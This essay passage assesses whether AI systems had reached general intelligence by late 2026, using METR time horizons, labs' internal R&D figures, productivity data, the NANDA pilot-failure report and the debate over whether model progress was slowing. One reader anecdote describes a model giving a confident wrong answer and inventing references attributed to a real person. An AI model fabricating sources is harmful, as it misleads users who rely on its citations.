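where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives one half. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 70 minutes for 80%, which makes $b$ roughly 0.6. The model's predicted success rate is then about 81% on a one-hour task and 66% on a four-hour one. Anybody who reads "12 hours" as the length of job one can safely hand over will be disappointed about half the time at that length, and quite often well below it.

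| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | about a human work week |

The figures for GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's results. The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes it from The Information, a technology news site. METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

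METR did not add Opus 4.6 until 20 February, so when the reply came out, the best published figure was about six hours, with a 50% chance of success. "Struggle" was a fair word for a system that would probably fail at a full day's work.

The measure expresses the difficulty of a task in human hours. People often misread it as how long an agent can keep going on its own, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short jobs strung together don't add up to a long horizon either, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier repairs. That is close to what the reply means by long-horizon reasoning.

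Task length doesn't fully explain the models' failures, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone caused the failures, they would have been spread more evenly across these tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late 2026) points out that METR treats the human times as exactly known and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The horizons' growth rate barely changed in any version of the analysis.

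*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for models. It is a poor guide between about 2 and 30 minutes, because tasks in that range are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation is close to what METR assumed, so the gains of 2026, all at several hours or more, aren't an artefact of the poor fit within it.

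A bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or longer, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The work-week figure dates from then. By December, the claim that models struggle with long tasks was out of date for well-specified technical work.

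### Work that no program can mark

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR compares the people in its measurements to new hires or freelancers with no background in the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

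This is more awkward for Chen and colleagues than the absence of independent goals, because it concerns cognitive tasks that some people do well. They could answer that few people can design a useful AI evaluation, and that nobody has to match METR's staff to be generally intelligent. That is reasonable, but they count expert-level performance in the models' favour, so they can't easily treat failure at expert tasks as irrelevant. The gap may also be closing, although a design can apparently be competent by METR's standard without being useful to METR. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, where models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

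Companies' data on their own work show a similar gap. In November OpenAI published figures on real tasks that its employees had assigned to AI agents, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They completed 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a model after training. The 46% success rate puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's everyday research near two to four hours, while the horizon on METR's tasks was around a week.

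Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes this difference. From general benchmark scores, he estimates that the best models of 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house figures of about 12 and 9 minutes of human work. When he uses the same models for both figures in each comparison, the ratios drop to 33 and 41.

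Those ratios shouldn't be taken too literally. Naam had to extrapolate the 26.7 hours, and one criticism he discusses is that some in-house tasks may be impossible, which would lower the companies' figures however good the models were. But even a ratio of 10 would matter. Someone who needs a job done right four times out of five can hand over much less of it than METR's headline figure suggests. For ordinary unsorted work, the reply's complaint about long tasks still had a good deal of truth in December.

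### How much human help is left

In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, the month of the exchange in *Nature*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of several measures that other companies could publish.

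The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is open to interpretation. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to check such numbers. That access will matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published conclusion, as AP (2026) put it, was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which doesn't show how much the models still needed people.

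Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The remaining 12% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26% because the two figures measure different things. Claude can lead a project while people supervise it, whereas at Google a single sentence of guidance might be enough to put a change among the 88%.

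The companies' figures also lack a human comparison. Programmers at large companies routinely review each other's code, and a junior employee's work might well show a rate of outside steering near 88%, yet nobody concludes that junior programmers lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues would need to show that models need about as much help as people in similar jobs, and of a similar kind, which neither company's figure can show.

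METR tried to measure the human share more directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each participant eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The pilot had only one task and compared the two models with each other, not with a person working alone. Still, the newer model replaced some hours of human effort, and the same method could track how many remain.

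The clearest case of long work with little human help is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, but no one had translated the whole argument into a form a computer could check. Anthropic published a complete version in September 2026. It reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents wrote this version in 11 days under one researcher.

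The agents couldn't treat this as thousands of unrelated exercises, because a definition in one part has to fit every theorem that uses it. So it is good evidence of sustained work, at least by a team. It also suggests that models need little human correction when something else corrects them. A proof checker rejects faulty steps immediately, as often as necessary, whereas a single researcher could hardly have read everything that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days.

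But people had supplied the goal, and mathematicians had known for three decades that a proof existed. The work is therefore weak evidence about task formulation, the item on the reply's list that still holds up best. OpenAI reported in its September post that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided which ideas to pursue and which results were worth following up. METR's staff had found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them.

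## Do modest economic effects count against the claim?

If machines with human-level general intelligence already existed, one might expect them to be transforming the economy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write in their Substack text that AI systems can reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, that AI will add little to productivity over ten years, and that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from it. They call this last finding "difficult to reconcile with claims of general intelligence".

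The argument needs two premises: that the economic effects are small, and that they would be large by now if AGI had arrived. The reply cites four works for the first premise and none for the second.

### Tasks that AI could speed up

For the claim about tasks, the reply cites *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues (preprint 2023, *Science* 2024). They used O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 labeled a task "exposed" if an LLM could at least halve the time a worker needed for it, with no loss of quality. Drafting a routine letter would count, but answering a question from a company's own files would count only with added software connecting the model to those files, so Eloundou and colleagues put such tasks in a separate category.

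Exposure measures whether an LLM could help workers do a task much faster, not whether it can do the task reliably. Nobody tested a model on the tasks, and a task can count as exposed even if a person has to check every line the model writes. The exposed share also wasn't always small. The preprint estimated that workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster with an LLM alone, and between 47% and 56% if they also had software built on LLMs.

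In the other paper cited for this claim, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2023) scored occupations by how much each depends on human abilities that language models might affect. Telemarketers ranked highest. A ranking of occupations can't show what fraction of anyone's tasks a model can perform. The reply's claim may still have been true in February, but neither paper establishes it.

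### How Acemoglu arrived at 0.66%

The figure for the whole economy comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. It concerns total factor productivity, which Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* defines as the output the economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. If a bakery makes 1% more bread with the same ovens and bakers, its total factor productivity has risen by 1%.

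Acemoglu used a standard result, Hulten's theorem, which for small changes gives

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of the economy's tasks that AI changes} \times \text{average cost saving on those tasks}$$

He filled in the numbers like this:

1. From the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, he calculated that exposed tasks make up 19.9% of the economy.
2. Not all of them will be worth automating within ten years. A study of computer vision, the analysis of images by machine, had found that automation would pay for 23% of the exposed work, and he applied that share to AI in general. This leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of the economy.
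3. He took the saving in labour costs from two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time that professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. In the other, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff by 14%. The average is 27%.
4. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so a 27% saving on labour is a saving of about 14.4% overall.
5. The gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%.

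That is the total for ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. After he adjusted for harder tasks, his ten-year estimate fell to 0.53%.

The reply quotes the 0.66% correctly but calls it "economic evidence", when it is a forecast. AI's ability is also an input to that forecast. The exposure ratings reflect what people in 2023 thought LLMs could do, and the labour savings come from tools of 2023 or earlier. If the exposed share, the share worth automating and the labour saving were each twice as large, the result would be eight times as large, or roughly 5.3% (the theorem is meant for small changes, so this is only approximate). Acemoglu's arithmetic can't show which inputs are right for the models of 2026, so using his result to argue that AI has limited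 ability is circular.

Acemoglu also set aside the possibility that AI would transform scientific research, because he thought large effects from this were unlikely within ten years. That assumption looks less safe after the mathematical results of 2026, although a mathematical proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't make factories more productive.

### The 95% failure rate

The reply's evidence about firms is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. The reply's reference list mistakes the project's name for a person's and credits the report to "Nanda, M." Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They labelled the findings preliminary.

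Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) quotes the sentence that made the report famous: 5% of integrated AI pilots are "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Headline writers turned this into "95% of AI pilots fail".

The definition of success is less clear than the 5% figure makes it seem. According to a note in the report, a specialised AI tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This criterion relies on what people told the interviewers, and a tool could meet it without earning millions. Fortune (2025), whose story spread the figure, gave a different description, saying the successful 5% achieved "rapid revenue acceleration".

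The denominator is also a problem, because the 95% of organisations without a system in production include the large majority that never ran a pilot. According to *State of AI Report by MIT*, a summary by the consultancy Rossman Partners, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised enterprise systems, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot got a system into production. More than 80% of organisations had tried general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which are closer to what Chen and colleagues were writing about, and about 40% had deployed them.

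Critics noticed some of this at the time. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) says that the report never presents data for the 95% and discloses little about whom the researchers talked to. BigDATAwire likewise found hardly any explanation of how they had calculated the figure. The sample is also in some doubt, since Fortune gave it as 150 interviews and 350 employees. arnon.dk's *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide"* objects that a pilot is an experiment, and a company that tries something for two weeks and drops it hasn't necessarily failed. Its author isn't neutral, since he works for a company with AI businesses among its customers. NANDA isn't neutral either. The report blames the failures on a lack of learning, and NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn, as Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail* (2025)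 mentions.

That diagnosis matters more for AGI than the percentage does. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), the researchers found that the biggest obstacle was that people and organisations didn't know how to use the tools or design work around them, although executives tended to blame the models' ability. BigDATAwire adds that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for those companies built themselves. If the same models succeed twice as often in one arrangement as in another, the models can't be the whole explanation. The reply cites the report's failure rate but omits its account of the causes.

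Still, Rossman Partners includes a weakness of the technology itself among the causes of failure. The report lists "poor contextual learning", meaning that the tools, unlike a typical new employee, didn't learn how a particular company works.

Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts the NANDA report with a Wharton School survey published ten weeks later. In that survey, 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Managers who approved a large purchase may be inclined to say it paid off, so this isn't strong evidence either. But it was available more than three months before the reply, and it contradicts the statement that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns.

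### What the numbers looked like in late 2026

The reply's economic sources all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer evidence on profits, if anything, supports Quattrociocchi and his co-authors more strongly. On 24 October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside tech.

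Slok compared seven technology giants, including Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue per employee at the seven rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026. At the other 493, it has stayed at around $550,000 since 2019, and profit margins have been roughly flat. Slok also found no sign that AI was raising productivity growth.

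The giants' gains are weak evidence of what AI can do, since several of these companies make their money by selling AI or the chips it runs on. The flat margins of the other 493 companies are better evidence, but AI's benefits may not show up in average margins. A company that uses AI to cut costs may have to pass the savings on to customers because its competitors are doing the same, leaving its margin unchanged.

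Slok's explanation supports both sides. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes him as writing that ordinary large companies can do without the newest model and won't pay for it. Companies that hardly use the best models will hardly benefit from them, however capable the models are. But Slok also writes that intelligence in business is mostly judgement, which depends on context, and that AI doesn't understand trust, unwritten rules or fairness. This is in line with the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, but Slok only asserts it, and his charts of revenue and margins don't show which explanation is right.

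Official statistics are more encouraging. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the average since the late 1940s and faster than in the 2010s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a faster rate for that quarter alone, but only 0.3% in manufacturing.

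The 3.6% is weak evidence about AI's effects. It is an annualised rate, so productivity rose about 0.9% in those three months, and the year's total implies that the other three quarters averaged only about 0.4% each. The bureau gave no causes. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic. That growth therefore began before most companies had generative AI to use. Quarterly growth varies so much that Acemoglu's 0.07% a year would be undetectable, and even an effect several times larger would be hard to detect.

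Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming tried to measure the effect more directly by asking workers. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, they reported that people who used generative AI in November 2024 said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. After averaging the savings over all workers, including those who didn't use generative AI, they estimated that it could raise productivity by about 1.1%, which is more than Acemoglu allowed for over a whole decade.

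However, people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Also, saved time adds to the output measured in economic statistics only if workers use it to produce something.

Spending on AI has had a large effect on the economy. Kotlikoff, introducing a November 2026 interview with Slok in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, calls AI essentially the only thing driving US growth in recent years and says it is on track to account for more than half of the country's net domestic investment by 2028. But a data centre adds to output while it is being built, whether or not the models inside it ever do anything useful, so neither Chen and colleagues nor their critics can cite this spending as evidence for their side.

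### Would AGI have shown up in the statistics by now?

The first premise is therefore plausible, though the reply's own sources support it only weakly. Returns outside the technology sector do seem small so far. Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer no evidence for the other premise, that AGI would already have produced large returns.

According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues answer in their essay that speed, efficiency and profitability are potential outputs of general intelligence, not defining qualities of it. This is a good reply to people who define AGI by its profits or its share of paid work. Many intelligent people earn very little, and people don't generally think a mathematician is less intelligent because she is badly paid.

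This argument doesn't fully answer the reply, which treats the economy as evidence about intelligence, not as part of its definition. If a firm hired a hundred supposed experts and its results didn't change in three years, the owners would reasonably start to doubt their expertise. They might also wonder whether the firm had given the experts any work to do.

The second possibility is the main alternative explanation for AI's small effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, a very capable system could have little visible effect for years, so a small effect would be a poor guide to its ability.

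Earlier technologies also brought modest gains at first. Factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors initially gained little because they kept the old layout, with every machine driven from one central shaft. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Slok quotes Solow's remark in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*. A J-curve here means that gains come only after a delay, while firms learn and reorganise. Slok leaves open whether AI will follow one.

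He has been more definite about the obstacles. In The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond..."*, he says that privacy requirements and the need to overhaul processes could delay gains in healthcare, banking, energy, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing for longer than markets expect. None of these delays depends on whether the system is intelligent. Similarly, a surgeon who moves abroad may drive a taxi for years while she waits for a licence, and her income during that time doesn't reflect her skill.

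Some invented numbers can illustrate how much the delays weaken the reply's inference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, and a 95% chance that we would see only modest economic effects by now if it hadn't. If AGI would spread quickly, so that the chance of seeing only modest effects with it was 20%, then seeing them should lower the probability that AGI has arrived from 50% to about 17%. If organisations are slow to adopt AGI, so that this chance was 80%, the same observation should lower the probability only to about 46%.

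| Chance of modest effects by now if AGI has arrived | Chance of modest effects if it hasn't | Probability of AGI after seeing modest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 80% | 95% | 46% |

The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly companies could make use of a human-level machine, and the comparison with electric motors isn't entirely fair to the reply. A factory has to adapt to a motor because the motor can't adapt to the factory, but a person can. Companies take on new staff all the time without redesigning their work, because a new colleague asks questions, remembers the answers and after a few months knows whom to call when the invoice system breaks. A machine with the same general ability ought to be able to do much of this too, at least in office work that requires no licence and involves no patient data. If firms must rebuild their processes around AI before it is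 useful, that is some evidence that it lacks part of what makes people easy to employ.

Poor memory is the most obvious shortcoming that could explain the modest economic effects. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and the NANDA researchers complained about tools that didn't learn from context. This is the best version of the reply's economic argument, but most of its support comes from the memory tests. We can't tell from profit figures whether a company gained little because the model forgets or because managers never bought it.

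## Were the gains from one model to the next shrinking?

Companies might also have gained little from AI because each new model was hardly more useful to them than the one before. Marcus suggested this in August 2025, when the computer scientist Cal Newport interviewed him for The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Marcus said he didn't hear many companies calling the models of 2025 "a lot more useful to them" than those of 2024, though the newer models did better on benchmarks. Newport repeats the remark in a companion post on his own site, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*

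His remark concerns what customers notice. It fits the complaint about benchmarks that Quattrociocchi and colleagues make in their February reply, but they don't argue that progress has slowed, and they even grant "impressive gains in narrow competence and fluency". A slowdown wouldn't refute Chen and colleagues' claim that models have reached a certain level, since a model could reach it and then stop improving. Rapid improvement wouldn't prove the claim either. The pace matters mostly because it determines how long a list of the models' failings stays accurate.

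### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had implied that GPT-5 might amount to AGI. Marcus called the product "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport thought GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. Within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back the older GPT-4o. The petition is weak evidence about ability, since people can miss a model's manner without thinking it was more capable.

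Newport attributes the shrinking gains to diminishing returns from size. GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved greatly on their predecessors because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Each was larger than the model before it and trained on more text. After GPT-4, developers kept making models larger, but the improvements were smaller. The New Yorker cites a report in The Information that Orion, an OpenAI model, beat its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. From about the autumn of 2024, companies put more effort into post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task.

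This supports Marcus's long-standing claim that making models bigger would not be enough. Newport also inferred that post-training would bring better products but no more large leaps. The mathematical proofs and week-long programming tasks of 2026 count heavily against Newport's inference, whichever stage of training made them possible.

One of Newport's readers objected that his title conflated LLMs with AI in general. LLMs might stop improving, the reader argued, but AI in general surely won't, because human brains and civilisations show how much more is possible. Marcus would probably agree. In December 2025 he described LLMs as a rehearsal for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

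### How errors can halve without users noticing

Suppose one person asks a model 50 everyday questions a week, and each new release makes half as many mistakes as the last. Another person gives the same models 50-step jobs, where one mistake ruins the job. In this example, the numbers are invented, mistakes are independent, and the model never corrects one.

| Release | Error rate | Wrong answers a week | Drop since last release | Capability score | 50-step jobs completed |
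|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8 | – | 1.66 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 8% | 4 | 4 | 2.44 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 2 | 2 | 3.18 | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 3.89 | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.60 | 61% |

For the person with everyday questions, the second release removes four mistakes a week and the fifth removes one every two weeks. They would have to check the answers to notice even that. For the person with long jobs, the second release seems useless because almost every job still fails, but the fourth and fifth each complete over 20 more jobs in a hundred than the release before. These gains eventually shrink too, since a sixth release would complete 78% of the jobs.

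The capability score shows how an index can report steady progress at the same time. Such an index puts tests of different difficulty on one scale, often with a formula like

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C - D)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of a test's questions that a model gets right, $C$ is the model's capability and $D$ is the test's difficulty. In the table, $D$ is 0, and $C$ rises by between 0.7 and 0.8 with every release. The people who maintain an index have to keep adding harder tests, because a score of 99% can't rise much. The units have no natural meaning, however, so equal steps on the index don't promise equal gains in usefulness.

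Frequent releases also make each improvement look smaller. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. If progress were steady, a model that replaced a three-month-old one would show less than a tenth of that improvement. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including 4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and 4.1, and attributes the stream of smaller upgrades to competition.

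Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* used this point against the gloomy headlines of that August. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals that were only months old, but they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. This is a fair criticism of people who judged progress from one release to the next. It weakens Marcus's remark less, because he compared models a year apart.

Much of the improvement was also in tasks that most people never give a model. A University of Edinburgh discussion of whether AI had reached a plateau cited GPT-5's score of 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly below the 44% reported for xAI's Grok 4. Later models did far better on that exam, but people using them for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday would have had no reason to notice the improvement.

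Specialists didn't always notice the gains either. A reader of Newport's site with a doctorate in a tiny field found ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything they had trained to do. After another reader promised a huge improvement from GPT-5's "Thinking" version, the specialist tried it on a puzzle from work. It gave a confident, wrong answer, then references that the specialist knew were fake because it had attributed them to the person who set the puzzle. A third reader, who used the reasoning models for deep searches, reported large gains in productivity. Because experiences varied so much, Marcus's impression of companies in 2025 may well have been accurate.

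### The jump in November 2025

It was out of date for programmers within about three months. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which people used through Claude Code, a program that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and try again when something fails. Fowler (2026) says in *November Inflection* that he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. He quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which they could solve many harder problems. The column of 50-step jobs shows the same pattern.

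On 18 February 2026, Willison (2026) linked to a New York Times essay by the writer and programmer Paul Ford. Ford wrote that Claude Code had always been helpful but "suddenly got much better" in November, and that he was now finishing side projects he had abandoned a decade earlier.

Some people who couldn't program noticed the improvement too. In *Claude Code for writers*, a Platformer writer said he used to ask every major new model for a basic piece of software and get something useless. With Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, he made a personal website in about an hour, though he had to correct some odd choices and outright errors. Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026) reported similar enthusiasm among professionals and amateurs in January. A later essay in the London Review of Books said that in programming the technology works and the jobs are disappearing, while in medicine,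 law and banking people were still discussing possibilities.

Most of these people follow the technology closely, and several write about it for a living. Revenue is a cruder sign of what customers think, but it covers many more of them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers rarely spend several times as much on a product they think has stopped improving, but some of the money comes from new customers discovering what older models could already do. Todd also points out that growth sped up partly because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, had become a larger share of the total.

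Marcus was still unimpressed in February 2026, when he told Business Insider that a viral essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer about what AI was about to do hadn't dealt with the limitations of current models. He added that "one should work from the facts" (*Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'*, 2026).

### The measured pace

Impressions can also be too favourable. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's survey on model use was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Measurements of what models can do are therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than people's impressions.

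The clearest evidence comes from November 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

The baseline period includes the release of GPT-5 and the New Yorker article, and it ends just before the jump that programmers noticed. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a fairly slow 2025, but it contradicts the expectation that progress would stay slow. The estimate covers one company and leaves out ill-defined work, and because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, outsiders cannot check much of it.

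METR's time horizons, which measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a human, show a similar change. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was a little over two hours, and GPT-6 Astra's in the autumn of 2026 was about a work week. That is roughly four doublings in 13 months, or one about every three months. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the error would have to be very large for progress to have slowed.

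Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to an October 2026 article in Decrypt. The lab's model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. By late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

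Neither lab reported a slowdown. The two may be progressing at different speeds, or their measures may differ, since scores on an index can rise steadily while the length of the jobs models complete rises rapidly. Both labs have commercial reasons to appear to be making progress, though Google did not make the more exciting claim in its report.

### Marcus's explanation of Claude Code

By April 2026 Marcus agreed that AI had made a large advance. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he applied that description to Claude Code and called it possibly game-changing. He attributed its success to neurosymbolic AI rather than to scaling. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, an approach he had advocated for 25 years.

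His evidence came from leaked source code. One central file has 3,167 lines and is largely a single nest of if-then rules, with 486 branching points and 12 levels. On X, Marcus counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and wrote that Claude Code was "still not AGI". In an interview at a 2026 software conference, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that the big companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while publicly saying that scaling would be enough.

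He is right that the software around a model matters. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, and the mathematicians and companies behind the proofs of 2026 relied on Lean, which is purely symbolic software.

But the timing doesn't fit his explanation well. Claude Code had existed for months before November 2025, and Ford already found it helpful. When it "suddenly got much better," it had a new model. Anthropic also kept changing the program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the neural half of the combination.

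It is also unclear what "neurosymbolic" excludes, since nearly all large programs contain thousands of if-then rules. One of Marcus's sympathetic readers pointed out that OpenAI had used simple string matching to flag objectionable output from GPT-3. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was part of one too, and the word can't explain what changed.

The specific tools give Marcus a better argument. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result can get an exact answer that it might have got wrong alone. But this also weakens his case against the essay. If pure LLMs can't reach AGI but LLMs with ordinary tools might, then Chen and colleagues could be wrong to call the system an LLM and still be right that AGI exists.

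### What Marcus got right and wrong

Fortune (2025) reports that Marcus has warned about the limits of LLMs since 2019 and about a possible bubble since 2023. His doubts about neural networks are older. In slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, he quotes a line he wrote in 2012, that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

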